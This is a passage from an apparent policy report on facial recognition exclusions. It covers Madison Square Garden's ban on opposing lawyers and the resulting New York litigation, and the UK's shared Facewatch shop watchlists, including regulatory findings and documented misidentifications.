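In February 2023 the company lifted the ban for firms suing Tao Group Hospitality, its restaurant and nightclub business, ABA Journal reported. These probably included Conlon's firm, since its suit concerned a restaurant. The suits against Tao were still pending, so the company evidently thought it could manage the risk of having those lawyers in the audience. NYSBA linked the change to the company's plan to sell Tao.

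### Alexander Woollcott and the law on ticket holders

The company wrote in its memo that a ticket is only a licence, which it can revoke, and that it may remove visitors "for any reason or no reason at all". That was generally the rule in New York, whose courts have not adopted New Jersey's rule against unreasonable exclusions.

The state's highest court had considered a similar ban more than a century earlier. The Shuberts, who controlled many theatres, barred Alexander Woollcott, the drama critic of The New York Times, from all of them after he published a review they disliked. They called his articles biased and inaccurate, and he replied that the articles expressed his honest opinions. The New York Appellate Division (1915) considered it immaterial who was right, because Woollcott's rights depended entirely on the state's civil rights law.

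He argued that this law, as amended in 1913, required theatres to admit everyone. He lost again at the New York Court of Appeals in *Woollcott v. Shubert* (1916). According to LexPlug's summary of the case, a theatre could exclude anyone for any reason except race, creed or colour.

Woollcott was in much the same position as the lawyers. The Shuberts had barred him for doing his job, and it made no difference whether he had done it honestly. They could enforce their ban without technology because they only had to recognise one well-known man.

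The legislature later gave theatregoers a right that Woollcott had lacked. Am Law Litigation Daily's *Litigator of the Week* dates the law, now section 40-b of the state's Civil Rights Law, to 1940. According to the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 40-B*, a place of entertainment cannot turn away anyone over 21 who presents a ticket a reasonable time before the performance, even if it offers a refund. It can still refuse people who are abusive or offensive there, or whose activities may lead to a breach of the peace.

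Section 40-b covers only theatres, burlesque theatres, music halls, opera houses, concert halls and circuses. In 1942 one New York court refused to extend it to a baseball ground, and another to cinemas. The judges in the cinema case reasoned that a film plays at hundreds of places, while someone shut out of a play may have nowhere else to see it. NYSBA pointed out that the same reasoning supports including live sport, since a Knicks home game takes place at only one arena.

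### The Hutcher rulings

Hutcher and nearly 60 lawyers from his firm sued under section 40-b. In November 2022 Judge Lyle Frank ruled partly in their favour, a decision the ABA Journal summarised in the headline *Lawyer can see Billy Joel but not Knicks at Madison Square Garden*. Frank issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, requiring the company to honour the lawyers' valid tickets for concerts and plays. The company could still keep them out of Knicks and Rangers games.

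The company appealed, and the Appellate Division, First Department decided *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* in March 2023. The court agreed with Frank that a lawyer who arrives with a valid ticket on the day of a concert or play, after the venue has opened, must be let in. Madison Square Garden counts as a concert hall when it holds a concert, but the law does not cover its basketball games. The court declined a request from an association of trial lawyers to treat the company as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve almost everyone.

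The judges also cancelled the injunction because the legislature had set a financial penalty for breaking section 40-b. They held that when a statute both creates a right and specifies the remedy, no other remedy is available. They took this rule from their own court's 1915 decision against Woollcott, a barred critic, although the legislature had since given ticket holders the right of entry he wanted.

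The penalty is between $100 and $500. After the ruling, the company could keep illegally turning lawyers away from concerts, and each refusal would cost it at most $500 plus the ticket price. If it had refused each of the roughly 60 lawyers once and all of them had claimed, the penalties would have totaled at most about $30,000.

In June 2023 Frank awarded $662.35 to one of them, Myron Rabij, whom the company had kept out of an event at the Hulu Theater. The award was the maximum penalty plus $162.35 for the ticket. The company had argued that Rabij could not have a valid ticket because it had revoked all the lawyers' tickets, including any they might buy in future. Frank replied that the company had to revoke a particular ticket, for a particular date, time and seat, or section 40-b would mean nothing. He chose the maximum because the company had "continually knowingly violated the law"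 after his earlier ruling.

His reasoning seems to let the company cancel a lawyer's ticket in advance if it finds the name in its booking records. But a lawyer who comes to a concert on a friend's booking has a valid ticket and a right to go in, although the company may legally turn the same person away from a basketball game.

In December 2023 the appeal court reversed the award in a second decision, also called *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2023). It held that the award was premature because the company had not yet answered the lawyers' amended complaint, but it let the section 40-b claims stand.

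By then the lawyers had said they would not pursue the case. Hutcher's firm dropped it because the ticket resellers' suit that had led to the ban was over, according to ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain*. The company still wanted a ruling because the earlier decision could count against it in related cases.

The lawyers therefore won a clear statement of their right to attend concerts, but no money. The ban was also hard to challenge because it lasted only as long as the underlying lawsuit, and once it ended the lawyers had little reason to keep fighting it.

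### New York City's biometric code

The second group of challengers contested the scanning. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 3* (2021) has set rules on biometric data in the city since July 2021. It applies to shops, restaurants and places of entertainment, including stadiums, so it lacks section 40-b's gap for sports.

The first rule requires a business that collects customers' biometric data to put a clear sign near every customer entrance. The business does not have to ask for consent, say whom it is looking for or give anyone a chance to object. A customer can sue for $500 if there is no sign, but must first give the business 30 days' written notice. If the business puts up a sign in that time and confirms this in writing, the customer cannot sue. A business that ignores the rule until the first complaint may therefore owe no damages.

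The second rule forbids anyone to sell, lease or trade biometric data, to share it in return for something of value, or to "otherwise profit from the transaction". Customers can sue over a violation without giving notice first. They can recover $500 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and a court can also order the business to stop.

Aaron Gross and Jacob Blumenkrantz relied on the second rule when they sued the company in March 2023. They sought to represent everyone whose face it had scanned at its New York City venues since July 2021. They alleged that the company shared face data with the supplier of its software and used the software to keep lawyers out, which deterred other lawyers from suing. They argued that the company profited from sharing the data because it then spent less on litigation.

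Much more money was at stake than in Hutcher's case. If the class had contained a million visitors, damages of $500 each would have come to $500 million.

In January 2024 a magistrate judge recommended that the district judge let this claim proceed and dismiss two others. One alleged unjust enrichment, and the other relied on a state law against using people's pictures for trade without their consent. Hutcher's group had also relied on the picture law, arguing that the ban helped the company win better settlements. Frank was not persuaded that this amounted to using their photographs for advertising or trade.

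District Judge Lewis Kaplan disagreed with the magistrate judge and dismissed the remaining claim in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Beats Suit Over Facial ID System at Venues* (2024). The dispute was over the meaning of "transaction". Biometric Update's *MSGE wins dismissal of biometric data privacy law allegations* reports that Kaplan thought the only possible transactions were the company's contract with its supplier and the transfer of data for matching. The company was the customer in that arrangement, and he wrote that calling a purchase a profit "defies common sense". Any saving on lawsuits came from the wider programme of excluding lawyers, which the code did not forbid.

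This is probably the better reading. The sign rule assumes that a business may collect and share biometric data if it tells the public. Eversheds Sutherland's *Plaintiffs' attorneys continue to test class action theories* notes Kaplan's concern that the plaintiffs' interpretation would make any benefit from the data illegal. Under that interpretation, even a shop that used face recognition to prevent thefts would be profiting from the data. The result might have been different if the supplier had given the company a discount in return for the face data, because the company would then have gained from the exchange itself.

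Kaplan acknowledged that the company's use of the data might be objectionable. But the plaintiffs had not alleged that its signs were missing or inadequate, and the code does not stop a business with proper signs from putting anyone on its exclusion list. The Council passed the code a year and a half before the lawyer ban began. According to Constangy's *Fan challenges use of facial recognition at New York Mets' Citi Field*, the Council was mainly worried about how venues stored and managed the data, and experts had warned it that venues could sell the data to marketers.

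In October 2024 a baseball fan named Chris Dowling sued the New York Mets under the same clause. He alleged that their stadium, Citi Field, had used face recognition since at least 2018 and had 187 cameras for the purpose. When the system matched a visitor to the stadium's "do not admit" list, guards checked the person's identity document and called the police if the name on it was also the name on the list. This check is stricter than comparing two pictures, because a stranger who looks like someone on the list will usually have a different name.

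Dowling argued that the Mets profited because they needed fewer guards and because ticket prices included the cost of the system. Eversheds Sutherland calls these theories seemingly contradictory, since one treats the system as a saving and the other as an expense. Neither theory explains how the club gained from giving data to its supplier, and the Gross case had failed for lack of that explanation.

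The Mets moved the suit to federal court. This was risky for them because a class can recover fixed damages of this kind in federal court but not in New York's state courts. They asked the judge to dismiss the case, and Dowling then withdrew his claim under the second rule and the rest of his claim under the code. He kept his claims for unjust enrichment and under the state's consumer protection law. The Mets answered the consumer protection claim by arguing that the public already knew about the cameras. The press does not appear to have reported how those claims ended.

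### The liquor licence

The State Liquor Authority licenses the company's venues to sell alcohol, and state rules require licensed venues to admit the public. The authority charged that the company had broken those rules by barring lawyers. NYSBA wrote in 2023 that the authority had begun proceedings to revoke the licences. Losing its licence would hurt an arena far more than a $500 penalty, because it could no longer sell alcohol at any game or concert.

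According to Kost (2026), in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*, Dolan sued the authority and called it a "gangster-like governmental organization". He also went on television with a flyer that showed the phone number and email address of the man who ran the authority. He lost the suit, and the authority continued with its charges.

In July 2026 it dropped them. Under a settlement, Madison Square Garden, Radio City and the Beacon Theatre each paid $10,000, the maximum penalty, for an "unauthorized corporate-change charge" that had nothing to do with lawyers or face recognition. A company spokesperson called it an administrative error.

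The authority's spokesperson, Jade Kraft, said that nobody should take the withdrawal as approval of any exclusion policy and that the authority could still examine future complaints. Kraft added that the authority was reviewing whether its rules should deal with access to licensed premises, which suggests some doubt about whether the existing rules covered the ban.

The charge raised the difficult question of which reasons for exclusion are acceptable. A bar can presumably turn away a customer who started a fight there the week before, so a duty to admit the public can't mean a duty to admit everyone. The authority would have had to answer that question, but it settled first. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan borough president, thought the authority should have used its powers more aggressively. Rubinstein and Kilgannon (2026), in *Inquiry Into Dolan's Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap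 on Wrist*, quoted him as saying he was "disappointed".

Even a victory for the authority would have protected people only at places that serve alcohol. The company kept the ban through three years of pending charges.

### Official criticism and the state bar's proposals

Other officials criticised the ban but did not stop it. In November 2022 Kathaleen McCormick, a Delaware judge hearing a shareholder suit against the company, called the policy "the stupidest thing" she had ever read. She also suggested that the company had a vindictive motive for sending the letter to 90 opposing lawyers.

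In January 2023 the office of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, wrote to the company, warning that the policy might break section 40-b and the state and city laws against discrimination and retaliation. The office was particularly concerned that lawyers might refuse to take sexual harassment and employment discrimination cases. In its memo, the company had already promised to check each case against the retaliation laws before imposing a ban. James's office asked for a justification by 13 February, but it does not appear to have sued.

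Several state and city politicians also asked the company to stop. According to the class action complaint, the company responded by withdrawing one politician's invitation to drop the puck at a Rangers game.

NYSBA made a different argument, aimed at the lawyers who had helped the company create the policy. New York's ethics rules forbid tactics with no substantial purpose except to embarrass or hurt someone, and conduct that damages the administration of justice. NYSBA compared driving opposing lawyers away from a case to intimidating a witness.

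The company's lawyers could use the reasons in its memo to argue that protecting employees is a substantial purpose. That defence is reasonable for a ban on the lawyers running a case but weak for a ban on all their colleagues. No disciplinary case appears to have tested it. The ethics rules also apply only to lawyers, so they would not cover an owner who drew up such a ban without legal help.

In November 2023 NYSBA's working group proposed changes to the ticket-holder law and asked the association to support a state Biometric Privacy Act. The bill closely follows the Illinois law, including its requirement of written consent and its damages of $1,000 and $5,000. This is how the proposals would have changed what an affected visitor could get:

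| Situation | Existing law | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| A venue refuses a lawyer with a ticket to a concert or play | $100 to $500 | $1,000 to $5,000, and possibly an injunction |
| A venue refuses a lawyer with a ticket to a professional or college game | Nothing | $1,000 to $5,000, and possibly an injunction |
| A venue with proper signs scans a visitor without written consent | Nothing | $1,000 or $5,000, and possibly an injunction |

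Injunctions would probably have mattered more than higher penalties. Even at $5,000 per refusal, a wealthy owner could pay the penalties and keep turning lawyers away, but a company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt.

Extending section 40-b to sport, however, could make it harder to ban fans for past violence. The law lets a venue refuse people for abusive conduct there, but the wording seems to cover only current behaviour. A fan who threw a bottle at a player last month could argue that the arena must admit him tonight if he has a ticket and arrives quietly. Stadiums often face this problem, though theatres rarely do, so a sensible amendment would have to allow bans for past violence.

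The Biometric Privacy Act would avoid that difficulty because it has no rule about whom a venue must admit. It would make the lawyer ban very hard to enforce, as the Illinois law apparently has at the Chicago Theatre, but the arena would also find it hard to spot the bottle-thrower.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. A state legislator had announced a bill against the practice by January 2023, according to Fortune's *NYC's Madison Square Garden expels so many critics using facial-recognition software* (2023). More than two years later, Ruff (2025), in *Privacy vs. Security*, described a biometric privacy measure that the legislature had introduced but not passed. According to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, a city bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces had the support of most Council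 members by August 2026 but was still pending.

### Whether the ban is still in force

The company still bars at least some of the lawyers who sue it. *A New York Cop Got Injured at a Boxing Match*, a May 2026 WIRED article, reported that the company had banned John Scola, who represents many of the city's police officers. Scola's client John Przybyszewski was working a paid security shift at a boxing event in the Hulu Theater in February 2025 and alleges that he was badly hurt in a disturbance in the stands. Przybyszewski sued the company, the rapper Lil Tjay and the boxing promoter, according to The Express Tribune's *Rapper Lil Tjay sued by NYPD officer over alleged MSG brawl* (2026).

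It is less clear whether the company still bars whole firms. Unlike Conlon, Scola was acting in the case himself, so his ban would fit either the original policy or a narrower one. The company does not appear to have announced an end to the wider ban, and its only known exception was for Tao in 2023.

Section 40-b gives Scola the right to attend a concert at the Hulu Theater if he buys a ticket, and the company would owe him up to $500 for refusing him entry. The company can still legally turn him away from another boxing match there, even if he has a ticket.

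## Shared shop watchlists in Britain, 2019–2026

In Britain, many shops belonging to different companies use a shared watchlist run by Facewatch, Sainsbury's supplier, whereas Madison Square Garden makes its own list of lawyers and enforces it at its own venues. According to Big Brother Watch's *Private sector use of live facial recognition* (2026), Southern Co-op was the first supermarket to invest in the technology. Home Bargains, B&M and Frasers Group, which owns Sports Direct, also use it.

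Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that wants shops to stop using face recognition, has helped many of the people whom shops wrongly accused. Much of what is known about these mistakes therefore comes from an opponent of the system.

### How an entry reaches other shops

Facewatch calls a listed person a "subject of interest". Under Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, as it stood in April 2025, a shop must report an incident with a formal witness statement. The statement has to justify the claim that an offence took place and give reasonable grounds to suspect this person. Facewatch says it reviews every report for both. The shop doesn't need a police report, so the reviewer has to rely largely on what the shop sends.

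Facewatch keeps pictures of visitors' faces for up to seven days, so that staff who discover a theft later can still upload a suspect's picture. It says it deletes the face templates of unlisted visitors immediately. It uses software to estimate age and normally leaves children and people aged 80 or over off the watchlist, unless their actions threaten someone's safety.

An entry lasts up to 12 months, or up to two years if an incident involved a weapon, an assault causing bodily harm, or a threat of either. Both periods run from the person's last recorded incident.

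The company does not send every entry to every shop. A 2022 legal complaint, as summarised by SmarterArticles, described a sharing radius of eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. An eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of the area of Greater London. A 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, more than four-fifths of the area of Wales.

This limit avoids Rite Aid's worst problem, in which an entry from the Bronx caused alerts in Los Angeles. But it also means that people who are wrongly listed can trigger alerts in the shops they are most likely to use.

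When the system finds a match, the receiving shop gets the pictures, the type of offence, any warning about violence and a percentage for the match. Its staff can use these to check whether the face looks right. They cannot open an incident report that another shop uploaded, so they have almost no way to check whether the accusation is true.

Rite Aid's staff saw no score, so the percentage is an improvement. However, Facewatch describes it as the "percentage of certainty" that the pictures match, and a similarity score is not a probability. A guard who sees 99% may reasonably think there is only a 1% chance of a mistake, and experiments suggest that reviewers already lean towards the software's answer.

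### Who is legally responsible

Data protection law puts most duties on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Facewatch says it is the controller of the shared database and advertises this to shops as a benefit, saying they need not "worry about the responsibility of taking the sharing decision". But its customer agreement also makes each shop a controller when it enters and uses data.

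The shop is therefore responsible for the accusation it uploads and for what its staff do after an alert, and Facewatch is responsible for keeping and sharing the entry. This division is sensible in principle, but it leaves a customer dealing with two companies, each of which has part of the evidence and can point to the other's mistake. TechRadar found a "dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame".

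### The rules on biometric and criminal data

The main laws are the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European data protection regulation. Article 6 of the UK GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Facewatch relies on "legitimate interests", which requires a business to show that it needs the data for a proper purpose and that the person's rights do not outweigh that purpose.

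Face templates and accusations of crime have extra protection. Article 9 generally forbids using biometric data to identify people, and Article 10 restricts the use of data about crimes, including suspected ones. The 2018 Act has an exception to both for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A business can rely on this exception if the processing is necessary for that purpose and for reasons of substantial public interest, and if asking for consent would defeat the purpose.

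This is almost the reverse of the Illinois rule, since British law accepts that a shop could never get a suspected thief's signature.

The exception still limits the reasons for a ban. Suing an arena is lawful, so a British arena would struggle to justify a face watchlist of opposing lawyers. Its owner could argue that a banned lawyer who came in anyway would be acting unlawfully by trespassing. But the owner would still have to show a substantial public interest in keeping the lawyer out of a concert. British law, if enforced, is therefore better suited than the Illinois Act to separating thieves from critics.

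Facewatch's customers have not always limited their entries to crime. According to Big Brother Watch, an earlier user guide allowed entries for antisocial behaviour, including begging, street drinking and vagrancy. In a video that Facewatch later deleted, its product development manager talked about discouraging "undesirables". The 2022 complaint also cited categories called "urban explorer" and "other".

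The ICO's *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, guidance for small retailers, says that before a shop installs face recognition, it must show that the system is necessary to prevent crime and that it has considered alternatives. The shop must decide case by case whether to add someone to the list. It also needs clear signs, a policy document for criminal data and a written assessment of the risks, including the risk of identifying the wrong person. Much depends on how strictly a regulator interprets "necessary", which regulators in other countries have tested more formally.

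The same guidance gives a low-tech example, in which a shopkeeper called Ruth bars a violent customer and puts his picture on a notice that only her staff can see. She sets a date to review it, perhaps three months away. By contrast, Facewatch keeps an ordinary shoplifting entry for up to a year and can share it with shops across hundreds of square miles.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 may make the legal position easier for shops. It created a "recognised legitimate interest" in preventing crime, which a business can rely on without weighing its interest against the person's rights. The ICO suggests this basis for sharing allegations among colleagues, but for face recognition it tells shops only to find "an appropriate lawful basis". Shops using face recognition must also still meet the separate tests of necessity and substantial public interest.

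### The ICO's investigation of Facewatch

In 2019 the ICO published an opinion on police use of live face recognition, and in 2021 it published another on the technology's use in public places. It then investigated Facewatch and sent the company its conclusions in February 2022. Big Brother Watch filed its complaint against Facewatch and Southern Co-op that July, after the ICO had reached its main findings.

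In a letter closing the case on 28 March 2023, the ICO (2023) listed eight provisions that it had told Facewatch the company was breaching. They covered fairness and transparency, the purpose of the processing, how long Facewatch kept data, its lawful basis, biometric data, criminal data, the exception for preventing unlawful acts, and the rights of children. Overall, the ICO thought Facewatch had failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against the rights of the people it scanned and listed.

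The formal findings did not include a breach of the separate duty to keep personal data accurate, so they did not cover false watchlist entries, which have since caused several of the best-documented mistakes.

The ICO agreed that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose. It decided to take no regulatory action because of changes Facewatch had made or promised, but it blacked out their details in the letter it released. Bonner (2023), an ICO deputy commissioner, described some of the changes in a blog post. Facewatch would concentrate on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, keep vulnerable people off the list and appoint a data protection officer.

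An ICO official told The New York Times that Facewatch had put up more signs, shared information about fewer offenders and sent fewer alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. Nick Fisher, who runs Facewatch, had said in 2022 that the company would keep repeat offenders' pictures for one year instead of two after their last offence.

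These changes probably helped some people, since a shorter retention period takes people off the list sooner and a smaller pool of shared entries causes fewer false alerts in other shops. But the 2025 privacy notice sets no minimum theft value and does not require more than one incident. Big Brother Watch says the ICO had told retailers to list only serious or repeat offenders, but The Guardian reported in 2025 on a woman who had been on the list after a dispute over 39p worth of paracetamol.

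### How Facewatch described the outcome

Facewatch announced that an "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch" and that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. According to Big Brother Watch (2023), Facewatch put the "Clears the Way" slogan above the ICO's logo on a banner at a trade event. Police Professional repeated the "fully compliant" claim in its headline, *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO*.

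The ICO had not said this. On 22 May 2023 it asked Facewatch to revise the statement and remove the logo, and it added a paragraph to Bonner's post saying that the decision was "not a blanket approval". Facewatch deleted its announcement. It now correctly says on its website that the ICO required no regulatory action, but does not mention the eight breaches.

The ICO was partly to blame for the confusion. Bonner's post referred only to "areas of concern", and the public learned about the breaches after Big Brother Watch obtained the letter through a freedom of information request. A formal enforcement notice would have set out what Facewatch had done wrong and what it had to change, and other suppliers could have read it.

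### The reported mistakes, by cause

The cases below have reached the press or Big Brother Watch. The causes are mostly those that Facewatch or the shop gave.

| Cause | Person | Shop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software error | "Sara", 19 | Home Bargains, Manchester, reported 2024 | The system took her for someone else |
| Staff approached the wrong person | Warren Rajah, 42 | Sainsbury's, Elephant and Castle, 2026 | The alert was about another customer |
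| Staff approached the wrong person | Matt Arnold | Sainsbury's, East Dulwich, 2026 | Staff apparently mishandled a correct alert |
| False or unsupported entry | Byron Long, 66 | B&M, Cardiff, 2025 | CCTV showed that he had paid |
| False or unsupported entry | Danielle Horan | Shops in her area, reported 2025 | Staff removed her twice |
| False or unsupported entry | A woman aged 64 | Home Bargains, reported 2025 | The shop accused her of stealing paracetamol |
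| False or unsupported entry | Ian Clayton, 67 | Home Bargains, 2026 | The entry wrongly linked him to a theft |
| Unclear | Anamaria Mihai | Sports Direct, Woolwich, 2026 | Misidentified |
| Unclear | Lavinia MacIntyre | Budgens, Stony Stratford | Misidentified |

False entries account for four of the seven cases with a known cause. The seven cases are not a random sample, and false entries may be easier to prove because the customer can produce a receipt or ask for the CCTV. Even so, only one of the seven was a software error, which is striking given how much of the public argument is about the software's accuracy.

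Sara's case is the clearest failure of face matching. The system flagged her within a minute of her going into a shop to buy chocolate. Staff searched her bag, made her leave and told her that other shops using the system would bar her too. Facewatch later admitted that both its software and its "super-recogniser", a person unusually good at recognising faces, had been wrong. A person had therefore checked the match before the alert and made the same mistake as the software.

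Sainsbury's staff made a mistake after a correct alert in Rajah's case, and apparently in Arnold's too. Sending staff the visitor's picture, with the time and entrance used, might prevent some of these mistakes, but a busy guard can still confuse two people dressed alike.

Long's entry passed a review that was supposed to confirm reasonable grounds for suspicion. This shows a weakness in the review, whether someone at B&M invented the theft, misread the footage or attached the wrong picture.

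Clayton was told to put everything down and leave because the system had identified him as a shoplifter. Other shops in Horan's area received her watchlist entry, and staff accused her of theft in two incidents. She and Sara told staff they were innocent, but this made no difference, perhaps because a real shoplifter would also have denied it.

### Entries made out of malice

In May 2026 a security guard told The Guardian that people had ended up on the list for malicious reasons. This single account is the main evidence that shop workers use a shared watchlist to settle grudges. It does not show how often this happens, and no regulator or court appears to have tested it.

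Facewatch generally answers doubts about its entries by saying it has rules against unsupported ones. In reply to Big Brother Watch's campaign, it said it shared pictures only of "witnessed and evidenced offenders". Its privacy notice warns that the ICO could fine or censure anyone who uploads data in breach of the rules.

The rules are likely to deter careless accusations more than deliberate false ones. A guard with a grudge can write a convincing witness statement, and ordinary CCTV will show that the customer was in the shop. The reviewer at Facewatch was not there, so if the guard falsely says the customer hid something under a coat, only a fuller look at the footage or a stock check could disprove it.

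The guard's claim is therefore plausible, and the Long case supports it by showing that a false entry can get onto the watchlist. But none of the named cases in the table involves proven malice. Facewatch could find out more by checking a random sample of entries against the original footage, looking especially at workers who enrol unusually many people. It does not appear to have published any such audit.

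Malicious entries also make the report's two harms harder to tell apart. A guard who makes one excludes the person he wants to exclude, but for a bad reason. For the shop's owner and every other shop that receives the alert, the entry is an error.

### Getting off the list

Staff might not explain the accusation when they tell a wrongly listed person to leave. Clayton rang the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recorded message telling him to send an email.

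Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* advises the person to ask the shop which company supplies its system, then send both the shop and the supplier a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of their data. The person attaches a picture of their passport or driving licence and a photograph of their face so that the companies can confirm who is asking. Someone the system has wrongly flagged therefore has to give its operator a better picture of their face. Facewatch says it deletes proof of identity after checking it.

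The companies have a month to reply. If the entry is false, the person can demand that the companies correct or delete it, and can ask them to stop using it while they check. If the companies refuse, the person can complain to the ICO. Big Brother Watch also suggests writing to an MP.

Access requests eventually work for some people. Clayton learned through one that the system had linked him to a theft. But for up to a month he would not have known what he was accused of, and until someone removed the entry, he could have set off an alert at any nearby shop that used the system.

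Facewatch also removes an incident if the authorities find that there was no crime, a court finds the person not guilty, or proceedings end. This is little help to people whose entries never led to an investigation or trial.

Shops have offered little compensation. Sainsbury's gave Rajah a £75 voucher, and B&M offered Long £25, which he refused. People can sue for compensation, including for distress, over breaches of data protection law. Unlike the Illinois Act, that law sets no fixed sum, so each claimant has to prove what happened and how it affected them. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case under an earlier version of the law, the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim a uniform sum for millions of people without such proof. It would therefore be hard to bring the kind of mass claim that made Illinois companies cautious.

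### What 99.98% accuracy leaves out

Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate. It sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, or about 43,000 a month, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. If 99.98% of those alerts identified the right person, about 103 would have been wrong that year, or about nine a month.

Facewatch says it runs a second algorithm on every match and sends an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or an analyst thinks the faces match. These steps should remove many errors before they reach a shop. In the New Zealand supermarket trial, by contrast, staff did not confirm 31% of alerts. At that rate, about 13,000 of Facewatch's alerts a month would go unconfirmed.

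The gap between nine and 13,000 probably reflects differences in counting more than differences in software. The New Zealand figure may include some correct alerts, while Facewatch's depends on its own judgement of which matches were right. To check these figures, an independent auditor would have to compare the pictures again for a sample of alerts, including those for which staff clicked "no match".

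Even a perfect audit of match accuracy would miss most of the mistakes in the table, because Long's alert and the alert that led staff to Rajah would both count as accurate.

If one entry in 100 were false and false entries set off alerts as often as true ones, about 430 alerts a month would flag someone who had done nothing wrong. That would be roughly 50 times the number of software errors that Facewatch's figure implies. Nobody has published the real share of false entries, but this example shows why it matters more than a further small gain in matching accuracy.

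The total number of alerts more than doubled in 2025, from 252,943 in 2024. The reduction in alerts after the ICO's investigation therefore did not last, at least for the system as a whole, though some of the growth presumably came from new shops.

### Sainsbury's expansion and the 90% claim

Sainsbury's began trials in Sydenham, south London, and at Bath Oldfield Park in 2025. By February 2026 it was using Facewatch in seven London shops, according to Big Brother Watch's *Man wrongly kicked out of Sainsbury’s shop using facial recognition* (2026). It kept expanding after the publicity about Rajah that month. By July it had the system in 55 stores and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

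The chain has serious reasons to want effective protection from crime. The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) cites a trade estimate of almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against shop staff a year.

Sainsbury's says that 90% of the people the system identifies do not return, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). This may reflect deterrence, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have returned anyway. The system also cannot count listed people who return with their faces covered or whom it fails to recognise. Some of those who stay away may steal from other supermarkets instead. The 90% would also include any innocent customers who were too humiliated to come back.

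Sainsbury's other figure, a 46% fall in logged incidents, is more useful because it at least measures something the company wants to reduce. To attribute the fall to Facewatch, Sainsbury's would need to compare these stores with similar ones that did not have the system over the same months. If it chose stores just after a bad spell of theft, some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

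An earlier customer, a retailer with 23 shops, estimated that Facewatch had saved it £50,000 since 2020, Biometric Update reported. That is a modest saving of about £2,200 a shop in total, although it leaves out any benefit to staff who avoided an assault.

Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group, a separate business from Southern Co-op, told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the group had no plans to use live face recognition. He could not see what helpful action would follow an alert, and he worried that confronting people would expose staff to more violence.

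### Tesco and the link to the police

Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reported on 30 November that Tesco would use retrospective face recognition and Auror, a crime-reporting platform, across 3,000 stores. Retrospective systems search recorded footage after an incident rather than alerting staff when someone walks in.

Searching recorded footage should prevent scenes like the one in Elephant and Castle, because staff don't have to find a suspect in the shop within seconds and can take their time over the pictures. But a mistaken search could link several thefts to the wrong person and make him look like a prolific offender. Harvey Murphy's arrest in Texas followed a search of this kind.

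Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, objected to "daily digital ID checks just to go to the supermarket", which describes Sainsbury's system better than it describes retrospective searches. She also objected that private policing systems are prone to error and abuse, which applies to both. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* makes clear that data protection law covers retrospective searches too.

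Facewatch is starting to work more closely with the police. In July 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company planned to alert officers about four seconds after a flagged shopper entered a store. SmarterArticles says this would apply to the most serious entries. In October the company began testing Facewatch Live, a free service that combines incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for participating forces. It would not name the forces, and it is unclear whether any of them receives the four-second alerts yet.

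Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police without telling* (2026) objects that people will not know that the police have their picture. This concern is fair, and a false entry is more dangerous if it can lead police to visit someone's home. But regular police involvement could also correct some entries. An officer who watched the footage of Long paying for his cat treats would have found no crime, and under Facewatch's rules that finding should remove the incident.

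### The ICO, the courts and Parliament since 2023

In its letter to Facewatch, the ICO promised to revisit the case if anyone reported further incidents. Big Brother Watch has since complained on Long's behalf, and in May 2025 it asked the ICO to stop a trial of live face recognition at Asda, according to *The Data Brief*, a note by barristers at 5 Essex. As of December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have announced enforcement action against Facewatch or any of these retailers.

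The privacy regulator's public statements have been encouraging to shops, with conditions. In April 2025, it told the media that retailers have a legitimate interest in using face recognition against crime, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*. Under its July 2026 guidance, small businesses can use face recognition if they meet a high bar.

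The courts have said little about private lists. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist. The same criticism would fit a system in which shop staff choose the names. But that part of the ruling rested on human rights law, which binds public bodies and does not apply directly to a supermarket.

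Sara began a legal challenge in 2024 with Big Brother Watch's support. No judgment appears to be public. A ruling could decide whether Facewatch's checks are good enough and how much compensation a falsely accused person should get, though a company that expects to lose has a strong reason to settle before a ruling.

Parliament has not passed a law on the subject. Big Brother Watch pointed out in February 2026 that no Act contained the words "facial recognition". The Home Office had opened a consultation on the technology in December 2025, but it was about law enforcement. In October 2026 people whom shops had wrongly accused described their experiences at an event in the House of Commons, co-hosted by the MP Allison Gardner. The government does not appear to have proposed rules for shops' own watchlists since then.

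## Necessity tests in Spain, New Zealand and Australia, 2018–2026
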